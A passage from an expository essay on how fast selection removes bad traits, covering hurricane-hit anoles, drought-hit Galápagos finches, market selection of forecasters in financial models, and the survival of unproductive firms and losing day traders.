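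Evidence from other islands is mixed. On Dominica, *Parallel increases in grip strength in two species of Anolis lizards* reports stronger grips after Hurricane Maria but little change in toepad size. In Puerto Rico, Acevedo, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence of predicted phenotypic changes after hurricane disturbance*, measured 216 forest anoles before the 2017 storms and 4 and 15 months after them. They found no clear decrease in body size or increase in front-leg length, but did not measure toepads. The danger from the same hurricane evidently depends on where a lizard lives. A lizard blown off a small cay may land in the sea, whereas these anoles lived at least 10 kilometres inland and could drop to the forest floor. Michaud, Hagey and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Morphometric Assessment of Toe Shape in Forest and Urban Lizards*, studied a different Puerto Rican species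 and found that toe shape changed differently in forests and in towns.

### Finches in a drought

The best-documented case of selection by a rare disaster comes from Daphne Major, a Galápagos island. In 1977 only 24 millimetres of rain fell, and the medium ground finches did not breed. Their numbers dropped from about 1,400 to a few hundred, according to the Open University's *Natural selection in Darwin's finches*. Small seeds ran out, and only birds with large beaks could crack the big, hard seeds that remained. The average beak was 9.2 millimetres deep before the drought and 9.9 among the survivors. Their offspring averaged 9.7, keeping about 70 per cent of the survivors' advantage.

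Another drought came in 2003 and 2004, with almost the same rainfall, and this time birds with small beaks survived better. Grant and Grant (2006), in *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches*, attribute the reversal to the large ground finch, a species that had settled on the island in 1982 and eaten most of the hard seeds. Average beak size in the next generation of medium ground finches was 0.7 standard deviations smaller, the largest evolutionary change in 33 years of study.

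Geneticists later compared 37 birds that survived this drought with 34 that died. Science in the Classroom's *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches* reports a selection coefficient of 0.59 against birds with two copies of the large-beak version of one region of the genome. That is about 60 times the figure for the firms' crisis habit, but it applies only to the generation that lived through the drought, while the firms' figure is an average that includes all the quiet decades.

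### Why selection reached these traits

In both cases enough animals survived, and the survivors differed from the dead in a useful way. Some disasters are too severe for this. The 2004 drought also killed nearly all the large ground finches on Daphne Major. Of the birds that Grant and Grant had measured, 4 of 36 males and 1 of 38 females survived. The surviving males did not differ from the dead ones in any measured trait. The species nearly died out on the island without becoming better adapted to drought.

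The disasters also recurred many times within the history of each species. In *Recurrent patterns of natural selection in a population of Darwin's finches*, Price, Grant and Gibbs found selection for deeper beaks in all three periods of high mortality they studied on Daphne Major. The worst-hit places in the 2020 anole study had about four strong hurricanes in 70 years. Acevedo and colleagues count roughly one anole generation per year, so a strong hurricane came about once every 17 or 18 generations. If large toepads added 20 percentage points to survival in a hurricane, *s* would average about 0.011 per generation.

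This advantage is nearly the same as the firms' 0.01. But a lizard generation lasts a year, so a trait with this advantage could go from 1 per cent to 50 per cent of the population in about 400 years, and anoles have lived with hurricanes for far longer than that. A firm generation in the example lasts a decade, so the same change would take firms 4,600 years, and few industries have lasted even 400.

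Finally, anoles climb with their toepads and finches eat with their beaks every day, not just during disasters. Everyday selection had already built both organs, and the populations already contained larger and smaller versions, so the storms and droughts only had to change which sizes were common. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim about complex adaptations, since neither disaster produced an organ that was useless the rest of the time. A firm's ability to raise money quickly might be similar, because it helps in ordinary years as well as in a crisis, but a plan for a crisis that nobody in the firm has experienced has no everyday use.

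Selection from everyday use can also undo the effects of a disaster. Heavy rain in 1983 brought back plants with small, soft seeds on Daphne Major, and small-beaked finches did better again. Within a few years, this more or less cancelled the gains of 1977, as *Fluctuating selection* describes.

### Defences that go unused

Biologists speak of relaxed selection when a threat disappears or becomes so rare that a defence against it no longer affects survival. Copying errors then gradually damage the defence. If the defence also has a drawback, such as time spent on guard, selection removes it.

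A defence can survive occasional copying errors if selection replaces the carriers lost to them. Suppose a fraction *u* of carriers lose the trait in each generation. If *u* is smaller than the selective advantage *s*, the trait settles at about 1 − *u*/*s* of the population, and if *u* is larger, the trait disappears. With *s* at 0.01 per decade, the crisis habit lasts only if fewer than 1 per cent of the firms that have it lose it each decade. If half a per cent lose it each decade, only half of all firms would have it in the long run. The habit would die out even if firms forgot it on average only once every 500 years, a period in which most firms would replace their entire staff many times.

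An Australian conservation project showed how quickly a burdensome or fragile defence can disappear. In 2003 conservationists moved northern quolls, cat-sized marsupial predators, to an island to protect them from poisonous cane toads. The island had no dingoes or feral cats. *The perils of paradise* (Jolly, Webb and Phillips, 2018) later compared the island quolls with mainland ones. Mainland quolls recognised and avoided the smell of dingoes and cats, and so did their captive-born young, which had never met either predator. The island quolls and their young did not, having lost the behaviour within 13 generations.

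Thirteen generations are probably too few for copying errors alone to have had this effect. Wary quolls may have spent less time feeding than bolder ones, or the few animals that founded the island population may have been unusually bold by chance.

Changes produced by a disaster sometimes last longer. *Contemporary Evolution of an At‐Risk Stickleback Population During a Severe Drought* followed a population of sticklebacks, which are small fish, for four years after a drought. Nearly all the traits that had changed during the drought, including the number of bony plates along the body, stayed changed. Only the length of one pelvic plate showed a clear trend back towards its earlier value. However, four years is a short time even for sticklebacks, and the fish may have had other uses for the traits once the water returned.

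## How fast markets move wealth to better forecasters

Population selection should be fastest in financial markets. A firm with a habit that helps in a crisis gains no advantage from it until a crisis comes, whereas every market bet that pays out moves money from people who misjudged the odds to people who judged them better. Nobody has to go bankrupt for this to happen, and traders carry their beliefs and winnings intact into the next round.

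The market selection hypothesis holds that these transfers eventually leave the most accurate forecasters with most of the wealth, so that prices come to reflect their beliefs. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces the hypothesis to Friedman's argument about firms and to finance economists of the 1960s. Paul Cootner, for example, argued in 1964 that any group with consistently better forecasts would accumulate wealth, and its forecasts would then have more influence on the price. Economists relied on this argument for decades before they tested it in models where the traders' own bets set the prices.

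### Wealth shares as probabilities

In Blume and Easley's leading example, each round has two possible outcomes, such as rain or no rain, and there is an asset for each. The rain asset pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The chance of rain is the same every round, and each trader has a fixed belief about it. The traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of their consumption adds the same amount to their satisfaction. Each trader therefore consumes a fixed fraction of wealth each round and divides the rest between the assets in proportion to how likely he or she thinks each outcome is, whatever the prices. The price of the rain asset then equals the average of the traders' beliefs about the chance of rain, weighted by wealth.

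Suppose Ana and Ben have equal wealth and save equally. Ana thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and Ben thinks it is 40 per cent. The rain asset costs 0.45. If it rains, Ana receives 0.5/0.45, or 1.11, for each unit she invested and Ben receives 0.89. Ana then has 55.6 per cent of their combined wealth, and the price rises to 0.456. If it stays dry, Ben has 54.5 per cent and the price falls to 0.445.

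Suppose a statistician with no money at stake starts out thinking that 50 and 40 per cent are equally likely to be the true chance of rain. After one rainy day, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, raises the probability of the 50 per cent hypothesis to 55.6 per cent. Ana's share of the wealth is also 55.6 per cent, and the two figures will stay equal after every later day. The price of the rain asset always equals the statistician's forecast. Blume and Easley therefore describe the market as a Bayesian learner, although neither Ana nor Ben ever changes their forecast.

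If nobody in the market holds the right belief, wealth moves to whoever is closest and the price settles on that person's mistake.

### What a wrong belief costs

Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of Ben's wealth to Ana's by 0.8, and each dry day multiplies it by 1.2, so one day of each multiplies it by 0.96. If the true chance of rain is 50 per cent, the natural logarithm of the ratio falls by an average of 0.0204 per bet, and the ratio halves in about 34 bets.

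The figure of 0.0204 is the relative entropy of Ben's belief, a measure of how far a belief lies from the truth. If the true chance is *p* and the trader believes *q*,

*I* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

It is zero for a correct belief and positive for any other. It plays the same role here as the selection coefficient, with each bet counting as one generation. If people like Ana start with 1 per cent of the wealth and everyone else is like Ben, Ana's group will typically hold half the wealth after about 225 bets. At one bet per trading day, with about 250 trading days a year, that takes less than a year, compared with 4,600 years for the crisis habit to spread as far.

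Luck can hide Ben's disadvantage for some time. After 34 bets he still has about a 30 per cent chance of being ahead of Ana, but this falls to about 2 per cent after 400 bets.

Smaller errors reduce a trader's relative wealth much more slowly, because near an even chance the relative entropy is about twice the square of the error. A trader who puts the chance at 49 per cent when it is really 50 needs almost 3,500 bets to lose half of his relative wealth. That takes 14 years at one bet per trading day, and about 35,000 years at one bet per decade. At one bet per decade, even Ben, whose error is much larger, would take 340 years to lose half of his.

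A trader can also make up for worse forecasts by saving more. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, the logarithm of the trader's discount factor minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs. The discount factor measures patience, and in the example it is also the fraction of wealth that the trader invests each round. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. If Ben invests 97 per cent of his wealth each round and Ana 95 per cent, his extra saving adds 0.0208 per round to his relative growth. His mistake reduces it by slightly less, so he eventually holds all the wealth.

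Patience matters more when bets are rarer. If those savings rates are annual, Ben's thrift makes up for an error of 10 percentage points with one bet a year, but only about 0.6 points with 250.

### Traders who learn

Ana and Ben hold fixed beliefs, but most traders revise theirs. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares learners by their regret. A trader's regret is how much more the logarithm of their wealth would have grown under the best fixed division of their money, chosen with hindsight. If two traders start with equal wealth, the difference between their regrets at any later time equals the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth. A trader therefore survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. A trader who learns the right odds too slowly can still lose everything.

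A Bayesian trader whose short list of possible odds includes the true ones finds them so fast that its expected regret never exceeds a constant. It drives out "no-regret" programs, which adjust to results without a list, because their regret keeps growing, though ever more slowly. But if the closest odds on the list are off by a small error ε, the Bayesian settles on those odds and eventually loses to any program that keeps approaching the true ones. Against an accurate rival, the Bayesian can expect to keep half the wealth for at most on the order of 1/ε² bets.

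In one simulation, the true chance was 70 per cent. A Bayesian whose closest hypothesis was 80 per cent bet against a slow trial-and-error program that had the right answer among its options. Against a rival who knew the true chance from the start, the Bayesian's error would halve its relative wealth about every 25 bets. Against the program, the Bayesian still held half the wealth about half of the time during the first 10,000 bets. Hundreds of thousands of bets later, the program held nearly all the wealth. So how fast selection removes a mistake depends on how good the best rival already is.

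The results also require winnings to compound. Easley and colleagues point out that in auctions or online retail, slower learners may earn a little in every period and never die out.

### Where the hypothesis holds and where it fails

Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of the hypothesis in 2000. Blume and Easley extended it to a wide class of economies in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). Their result requires equally patient traders, total resources that stay within fixed limits, and complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible outcome. Under these conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. Even among Bayesians who all find the truth, a trader who has to estimate one more unknown quantity than a rival learns more slowly, and the trader's wealth relative to the rival's shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number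 of bets.

When markets are incomplete, a trader with wrong beliefs can end up richer than one with accurate beliefs. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, an accurate trader knows that the only asset on sale doubles in value each period, while an optimist thinks it triples. This mistake leads the optimist to save more and so grow richer. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the accurate trader has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth. The accurate trader would gain by betting against the optimist's forecast, but no available asset allows that bet. In a more complicated version of the example, adding such an asset reverses the result.

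An economy that grows without limit causes a different problem, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. The strength of this effect depends on the shape of their utility function. If it is weaker for someone with worse beliefs and growth is fast enough, that person's extra saving can outweigh their bad forecasts.

Even where the hypothesis holds, selection can waste information. Suppose Ana leaves the market and Cleo, who thinks the chance of rain is 60 per cent, takes her place. Ben and Cleo are equally wrong in opposite directions, so neither gains on the other in the long run. The average of their beliefs is exactly right, but luck moves nearly all the wealth back and forth between them, so the price is usually near 0.4 or 0.6. If Ben were slightly more accurate than Cleo, he would end up with all the wealth and the price would stay close to his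 mistaken estimate. According to *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, a market that selects the most accurate person destroys the gains from balancing people's opposite biases.

Prices can also become accurate when the market doesn't reward skill. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, imagines bets on balls drawn from an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents of the urn before every draw. Unskilled traders each stick to a fixed guess about the chance of red, and there are enough of them to cover every possible guess. The proportion of red settles at a level nobody could have predicted, but some unskilled traders happen to have guessed it. If traders increase their saving enough when expected returns are high, wealth flows to these lucky guessers and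 the skilled traders lose everything. Prices still end up correct, so someone who saw only the prices would wrongly conclude that the market had rewarded skill.

### The dispute over noise traders

Noise traders are people who trade on worthless information. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in two papers that competition might not remove them. In the first, from 1990, noise traders take more risk than well-informed traders and so can earn higher average returns. That model keeps the number of noise traders constant, so it cannot show whether they would survive. In the second, from 1991, wealth changes hands, and overconfident traders can come to dominate the market.

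Blume and Easley (2008) object that prices in the 1991 model come from outside it, so its traders are not really trading with each other. If overconfident traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed traders could profit by betting against them.

High average returns also do not guarantee survival. Suppose a gambler stakes everything each round on a bet that is equally likely to raise wealth by 60 per cent or cut it by 50 per cent. The average gain is 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss leave only 80 per cent of the starting wealth, so a gambler who wins five rounds out of ten, the most likely result, has about a third of it left.

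De Long and his colleagues anticipated this point, writing that most individual noise traders would do badly but a lucky few would grow fast enough to make the group richer. Blume and Easley answer that this works only with an infinite number of traders. In any finite group, all of them eventually do badly if the game lasts long enough. Of a thousand of these gamblers, about three would be ahead after 200 rounds and almost certainly none after 1,000. After only ten rounds, however, the thousand together would probably be about 60 per cent richer. Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but people make rare decisions only a few times in a lifetime, and over so few rounds the lucky members of a large group can still make the whole group richer.

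*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) reaches a conclusion similar to De Long's by assuming that disciplined and emotional traders help each other. Disciplined traders profit from emotional traders' mistakes, and emotional traders benefit when disciplined ones make trading easier and correct prices. Each type does better when it is rare, so the market settles on a mixture. AI's lower trading costs increase the disciplined share, but they eliminate emotional traders only if the cost advantage is large enough. The model contains no prices and doesn't derive the mutual benefits from trades, so it shows that such a mixture is possible but gives little reason to expect one.

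### How long selection takes

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) studies investors who are wrong about the average growth rate of the economy. If everyone has the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually disappear. But with realistic values in the model, selection was "excessively slow". Slight differences in preferences could also let an investor with badly wrong beliefs take over the market.

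A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose yearly stock returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and an investor with logarithmic utility overestimates the average return by 2 points. The mistake reduces the logarithm of the investor's relative wealth by ½ × (0.02/0.20)², or 0.005, a year, so that wealth takes about 139 years to halve. Trading every minute would not speed this up, because the average return becomes clear only over many years and each extra trade carries correspondingly less information about it. Ben loses wealth quickly in his daily bets on rain because each day provides a new test of his belief.

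But separate mistakes add up. If the same investor made an equally large mistake about each of 50 unrelated investments, his relative wealth would halve in less than three years. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found a similar effect in a calibrated model with many assets. An investor who misjudged expected returns by 20 per cent lost almost 95 per cent of his wealth in about 25 years, which is equivalent to halving it roughly every six years. They contrast this with earlier single-asset models, in which irrational investors fell only modestly behind.

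Easley and Yang's *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices* models investors with correct beliefs who mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. In its calibrations, these investors still had, on average, more than half their original share of wealth after 100 years. Being 2 per cent more patient than other investors was enough for them to win in the end. These estimates all come from models, and they differ mainly because some mistakes are tested independently many times a year and others very few times.

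### Influence without wealth

Easley and Yang's loss-averse investors soon stop affecting stock prices, long before they lose their money, because they choose not to own stocks. By contrast, *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, working paper 2003, article 2006) describes traders who still move prices after losing nearly all their wealth.

In one example, the economy lasts 400 periods and people consume only at the end. The economy grows by 12 per cent per period on average, but a pessimist expects it to shrink by about 1 per cent. By period 100, an accurate trader almost certainly owns nearly everything. Yet over a wide range of conditions, the stock price fluctuates about five times as much as it would if everyone were accurate or everyone were pessimistic. The pessimist has spent their remaining money on claims that pay out only in extremely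 bad outcomes. Money is so valuable in those outcomes that the prices of these claims strongly affect today's stock price.

This example depends partly on its long wait for a single payout. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) lets traders consume along the way and uses a stricter definition of influence. It finds that when traders differ only in their beliefs, bad forecasters lose both wealth and influence, provided that relative risk aversion (reluctance to stake a given fraction of one's wealth) stays within limits. Outside those limits, traders can keep wealth without influence or influence without wealth, so the accuracy of prices is poor evidence of whether the best forecasters hold the money.

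### New traders, new money and missing assets

Most of these models have a fixed set of traders, but real markets keep gaining new ones. Suppose 2 per cent of all wealth passes to newcomers each year, and half of them make the mistake about stock returns that costs 0.005 a year. Investors with this bias will then hold about 44 per cent of the wealth indefinitely. Even if the mistake costs 0.12 a year, roughly the rate in Fedyk and colleagues' calibration, they will keep about 8 per cent.

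Existing traders also bring in new money. In Blume and Easley's models, people can sell their future income in advance, so a trader who keeps betting badly ends up owing nearly all of it to others. Real investors seldom stake wages they have not yet earned, so someone who loses this year's savings can come back next year with new savings and the same beliefs.

The models also assume that an asset pays out on whatever people disagree about, but no such asset exists for most strategic decisions. For example, no price shows what would have happened if a company's directors had turned down a merger. An investor who foresees that the merger will fail can profit by selling the shares. This moves wealth to a good forecaster, but the same directors may still decide on the next merger.

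## Why unproductive firms survive

A company's directors may never find out whether a merger was wise, but they can see from the accounts every year whether the company makes money. So if competition removes any kind of incompetence quickly, it should remove firms that need more workers, machines and materials than their rivals to make the same product. Economists have used records of individual factories to measure how common such firms are and how long they last.

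### How far apart firms in one industry are

Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how much a firm produces from a given combination of inputs. A common formula is

TFP = *Y* / (*K*ᵃ *L*ᵇ *M*ᶜ)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *M* is materials. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 per cent more of that input. If two factories have identical buildings, machines, staff and cloth, and one sews 120 shirts a day while the other sews 100, the first has 20 per cent higher TFP. The figure does not reveal the reason. Better management would raise it, but so would more skilled workers or newer machines if the records miss the difference.

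*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. These industries are narrowly defined. Syverson's *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012) gives saw-blade manufacturing as an example. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish industries. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) calculates ratios of 5.0 for India, 4.9 for China and 3.3 for the United States. Hsieh and Klenow's method produces larger gaps than Syverson's, so the ratios for India and China should be compared with 3.3 rather than 1.92.

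The gaps also last. According to Syverson, a plant whose productivity is 10 per cent above its industry's average one year is typically 6 to 8 per cent above it the next. If the advantage kept shrinking at that rate, between 8 and 33 per cent of it would remain after five years. The real differences probably last longer, because random measurement errors make productivity look less stable than it is. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) cites several studies in which plants near the top of their industry tended to stay there.

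Some of the measured productivity gap does not reflect competence. Most records contain a plant's revenue but not the quantity it produced, so a bakery with no rival nearby looks productive because it can charge more for bread. But correcting for prices would not necessarily shrink the gaps. Syverson notes that efficient producers tend to charge less, which hides part of their advantage. Hsieh and Klenow estimated that Chinese manufacturing could have produced 87 per cent more in 2005 from the same inputs if revenue productivity had been equal across the plants in each industry. When they tested for data errors by removing more of the extreme values, the estimate fell to 69 per cent. Their other tests did not settle whether the Chinese and Indian records were less accurate than the American ones.

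More productive plants are more likely to survive, and Syverson describes this result as nearly the same in every country, period and industry. But the effect is small. In Hsieh and Klenow's data, a plant that earns 63 per cent less than another from the same inputs is only 1.1 percentage points more likely to close in the United States and China, and 1.9 points more likely in India. If these are yearly rates, which seems likely because the underlying surveys are annual, an American plant at the 10th percentile of productivity is about 1.3 percentage points more likely to close in a given year than one at the 90th, which earns 3.3 times as much from the same inputs.

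### Improvement, growth and replacement

An industry's productivity is the average of its plants' productivity, with larger plants counting for more. It can rise because plants improve, because the better plants grow, or because better plants replace worse ones. Foster and colleagues separate these contributions with the formula

Δ*P* = Σ *s*₀Δ*p* + Σ (*p*₀ − *P*₀)Δ*s* + Σ Δ*p*Δ*s* + Σ *s*₁(*p*₁ − *P*₀) − Σ *s*₀(*p*₀ − *P*₀)

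*P* is the industry's productivity, *p* is a plant's productivity and *s* is its share of output, with 0 for the start of the period and 1 for the end. The first three sums cover plants that stay open, the fourth covers new plants and the last covers plants that close. Among the plants that stay open, the second sum corresponds to the selection part of the Price equation, and the first and third together correspond to the transmission part.

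Suppose an industry has three plants. Plant A makes half the output with a productivity of 100, B makes 30 per cent at 120, and C makes 20 per cent at 70, so the average is 100. Some years later, A still makes half the output but its productivity has risen to 104, B has grown to 35 per cent of the industry, and C has closed. A new plant, D, makes the remaining 15 per cent at 110. The average is now 110.5. A's improvement contributed 2 points of the increase, B's growth 1, D's arrival 1.5 and C's closure 6.

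In real industries, the share of productivity growth that comes from improvement within plants varies widely. In the studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, it ranged from 23 to 100 per cent for TFP and from 79 to 120 per cent for output per worker. A figure above 100 means that the other changes, taken together, lowered productivity. The studies covered different countries and used different versions of the formula, but timing mattered too. In American manufacturing, improvement within plants accounted for −12 per cent of TFP growth from 1977 to 1982, which ended in a severe slump, and 58 per cent from 1982 to 1987. In the earlier period, the plants that stayed open became slightly less productive on average, so all the growth came from output shifting to better plants as weaker ones shrank or closed.

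Replacement also matters more over longer periods. American plants that closed within a year had employed 2 per cent of manufacturing workers, but those that closed within ten years had employed 28 per cent. Over one year, new plants produced 3 per cent more per worker than those that had closed. Over ten years the difference was 42 per cent, although part of this reflects progress during the decade, because new plants were measured at the end of it and closed plants at the beginning.

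Mosiashvili and Jin (2025), in *Firm-level productivity dynamics in Iceland*, found that firm closures also added a lot to productivity growth there, though many weak firms remained in services that face no foreign competition.

None of these shares measures the full effect of competition. If managers improve a plant because they fear it will close, the formula counts the gain as improvement within the plant. A high rate of turnover doesn't imply strong selection either. Each year, more than one in ten American jobs disappears and more than one in ten is new. Most of this turnover happens within the same industry, but good and bad plants both gain and lose jobs.

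### A trial in Indian weaving firms

A randomised trial near Mumbai tested how much of the gap between firms comes from management. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial and a follow-up years later. The 17 firms were family-owned cotton weavers with about 270 employees each. They had been in business for 20 years on average, but their factories lacked routines that are standard in richer countries. For example, 93 per cent of the plants chosen for treatment recorded quality defects, but only 29 per cent checked them every day or by type of defect, and none had a regular procedure for acting on what they found.

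The researchers randomly assigned the firms to a treatment group or a control group. From August 2008, consultants spent a month assessing plants in both groups and recommending changes from a list of 38 practices, such as maintaining looms before they broke down and tracking yarn stock. They then spent four more months helping the treatment plants make the changes. The treatment plants increased their use of the practices by 38 percentage points and the control plants by 12. More than a hundred other plants in the area made no change on average.

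Output in the treatment group rose by 9.4 per cent relative to the control group, and TFP by 16.6 per cent. The plants threw away less cloth, kept their looms running for longer and held less yarn in stock. The owners would not share their internal accounts, so the researchers used the savings to estimate that these changes raised profits by $325,000 a year per plant. PEDL (2017), a research programme on firms in low-income countries, puts the cost of the consulting at about $250,000 per firm, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

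The treatment plants went from using 25 per cent of the practices to 60 per cent, but had dropped back to 46 per cent by 2017. The control plants went from 28 to 40 per cent and then back to 32. Treatment plants most often dropped a practice because a new plant manager had arrived, so part of what the firms had learned left with individual people. Even so, the researchers estimated from the number of looms per worker that labour productivity was 35 per cent higher in the treatment firms than in the control group, though with only 17 firms that figure is uncertain.

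The owners of the treatment firms could see the results, and they also copied the practices to their other plants. By 2017 those plants used the practices about as much as the plants the consultants had helped. But the researchers found no control firm that reported learning from a treatment firm.

Owners had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they did not know about them or did not expect them to be profitable. Bloom and Patnaik (2018), in *Management practices and productivity in India*, report that owners saw no need for quality control because their cloth was as good as that of other local firms. This illustrates Alchian's point that firms need only be better than their actual competitors to survive. The annual accounts showed how much a firm had earned, but not how much it would have earned with fewer defects.

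Competition did not correct the mistake either. Bloom and Patnaik explain that high tariffs kept out foreign cloth and a lack of outside finance kept out new firms. Well-run firms could have grown at the expense of the others, but owners did not trust anyone outside the family with important decisions. The number of male relatives available to help run a firm explained more than three times as much of the variation in firm size as management quality did. The best-managed firm in the trial had only one plant, largely because its owner had no brothers or sons to run another.

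Even without these obstacles, closures would have done little in nine years. Hsieh and Klenow's figure for India implies that a 16.6 per cent rise in productivity reduces a plant's yearly risk of closing by about 0.3 percentage points. Among 17 single-plant firms, that would prevent less than half a closure on average over the nine years. When the researchers returned in 2017, they found all 17 firms, but one in the treatment group was about to close after its owner died without a close male relative to take over.

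### Credit, protection and competition

A badly run firm can also survive because its lenders charge it less interest than they would charge a healthy one. Suppose a company's bank debt equals its annual revenue. If the interest rate falls from 6 per cent to 2 per cent, the company saves 4 per cent of its revenue, enough to turn a loss of 3 per cent into a profit of 1 per cent without running any better. A bank may offer such terms to a failing borrower because closing the company would force the bank to admit its loss. Economists call companies that survive this way zombie firms, and their usual example is Japan in the 1990s. Zombie firms also slow the growth of better rivals by holding on to workers and customers.

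Governments can also keep unproductive firms alive. Hsieh and Klenow found that state-owned plants in China had 41 per cent lower revenue productivity than private ones, a gap consistent with subsidies keeping unprofitable plants open. Between 1998 and 2005, the state's share of plants fell from 29 per cent to 8 per cent. Some of the least productive state plants closed, and the surviving ones improved. Over the same years, labour and capital moved to plants that used them better. Hsieh and Klenow estimate that this added about 2 per cent a year to manufacturing productivity. They found no such gain in India between 1987 and 1994, even though the government abolished many licensing rules then.

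*The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) studied firms in 24 mostly rich countries from 1997 to 2014 and found that those with persistently weak profits had become more likely to survive. Either cheap credit or weaker competition could explain this, and the finding alone can't distinguish between them. Cheap credit may even help the strongest firms most. In one theory the paper cites, very low interest rates give an industry's leader more reason to invest than they give rivals that are far behind.

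Strong competition raises productivity. Baily (2023) drew this conclusion in *Lessons from a Career in Productivity Research* by comparing the same industries in different countries. Sadun, Schuh and colleagues found that competition moves business away from badly managed plants, which is population selection. PEDL adds that the remaining firms improve because they want to survive, which is individual learning under the threat of selection.

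Competition leaves much bad management in place, even in the United States. Bloom and Patnaik report that 27 per cent of factories in a large American survey used fewer than half of a set of basic practices for monitoring performance, setting targets and rewarding staff. Almost half of the variation in the use of these practices was between plants of the same company. Competition between companies cannot easily remove a bad plant if its owner covers its losses with the profits of a good one.

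### Whether selection is weakening

Selection among firms happens when unproductive firms close, and also when productive firms hire and invest more than unproductive ones. Both hiring and investment seem to have become less responsive to productivity.

In *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025) measured how much firms in 19 countries expanded or shrank their workforces each year. This job reallocation rate fell in every country, by 21 per cent on average, over roughly the first two decades of this century. The main figures cover firms with at least 20 employees and leave out openings and closures, but the share of workers employed by young firms also fell.

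Firms might change size less because their productivity changes less from year to year, or because they hire and dismiss fewer people when it does change. Biondi and colleagues recount that Decker and colleagues, in a 2020 study of the United States, attributed nearly all of the decline in these size changes to weaker hiring and dismissal responses. In Europe both changes occurred. In German manufacturing, where the data are best, weaker responses explain about 40 per cent of the decline.

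Biondi and colleagues found little support in Germany for economists' usual explanation of weaker responses, that hiring and firing have become more expensive. When German firms became more productive, they increasingly raised their profit margins, which leaves less reason to expand. They also moved further towards methods that need less labour. Using less labour does not necessarily mean weaker selection, because a firm that installs robots can take customers from its rivals without hiring anyone. However, the movement of sales between firms slowed about as much as the movement of jobs, so automation cannot be the whole explanation.

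Investment has followed a similar path. The OECD working paper *Declining and diverging investment responsiveness to firm productivity* covers 17 countries from 2003 to 2022. Productive firms invest more in buildings and equipment than other firms do, but this gap shrank after the 2008 financial crisis and has only partly recovered. The link between productivity and investment is weaker in industries that depend heavily on outside finance, in countries with inefficient bankruptcy procedures and in markets that a few firms dominate. It is stronger where trade is more open. These patterns fit both the credit explanation and the weak-competition explanation.

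Firms may also be copying the best ones more slowly. Andrews and colleagues found that the most productive 5 per cent of firms in each industry had pulled away from the rest, which were catching up more slowly than before. Higher profit margins at the top accounted for less than a third of the widening gap. The gap grew most in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition.

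Estimates of how much selection has weakened depend on how researchers measure productivity. Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared two common measures in American manufacturing. Both predicted growth and survival similarly, but they gave different estimates of how well the economy directs resources to productive plants and how much this has declined.

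### Decades to remove a visible weakness

The closure rates give a rough idea of how fast selection works. A survival advantage of 1.3 percentage points a year is a selection coefficient of about 0.013 per year. If the two kinds of American plant kept their productivity, new plants resembled the survivors, and closures were the only form of selection, the ratio of weak plants to strong ones would halve about every 53 years. If the strong plants also grew 2 percentage points a year faster, the ratio of weak to strong plants' output would halve about every 21 years.

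These times may be too long, because errors in measuring productivity make the link between productivity and closure look weaker than it is. They may also be too short, because new plants often don't resemble the successful ones and old plants lose good practices when managers leave.

A single improvement in management makes a smaller difference than the gap between those two American plants. Better practices would take nearly 1,600 years to spread from 1 per cent of firms to half through closures alone, given the productivity gain from the Indian trial and the Indian closure rates. Both calculations concern a weakness that raises costs every working day. A skill might instead affect survival in only one year out of ten. If its effect in that year were the same as that of the gap between the American plants, closures would take about 530 years to halve the ratio of firms without the skill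 to firms with it.

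## Why losing investors stay and lucky ones look skilled

Investors can learn their results much sooner than factory owners. A day trader, who buys and sells the same share within a day, knows by the evening whether the trade made money. In Blume and Easley's models, these gains and losses steadily move wealth to better forecasters, but real markets have newcomers and hard-to-interpret track records.

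### Day traders in Taiwan

Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Fast or Slow*, studied every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. In an average month, almost 140,000 people day traded, just under 1 per cent of the adult population. Day traders as a group lost money after costs in all 15 years. They lost an average of 0.07 per cent a day before costs and 0.24 per cent after commissions and taxes.

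More than 75 per cent of day traders quit within two years, and those with heavy losses quit soonest. Traders who had lost almost 0.9 per cent a day were 72 per cent more likely to quit at any given time than those who had made a small profit. But traders who had lost just under 0.3 per cent a day were only 6 per cent more likely to quit.

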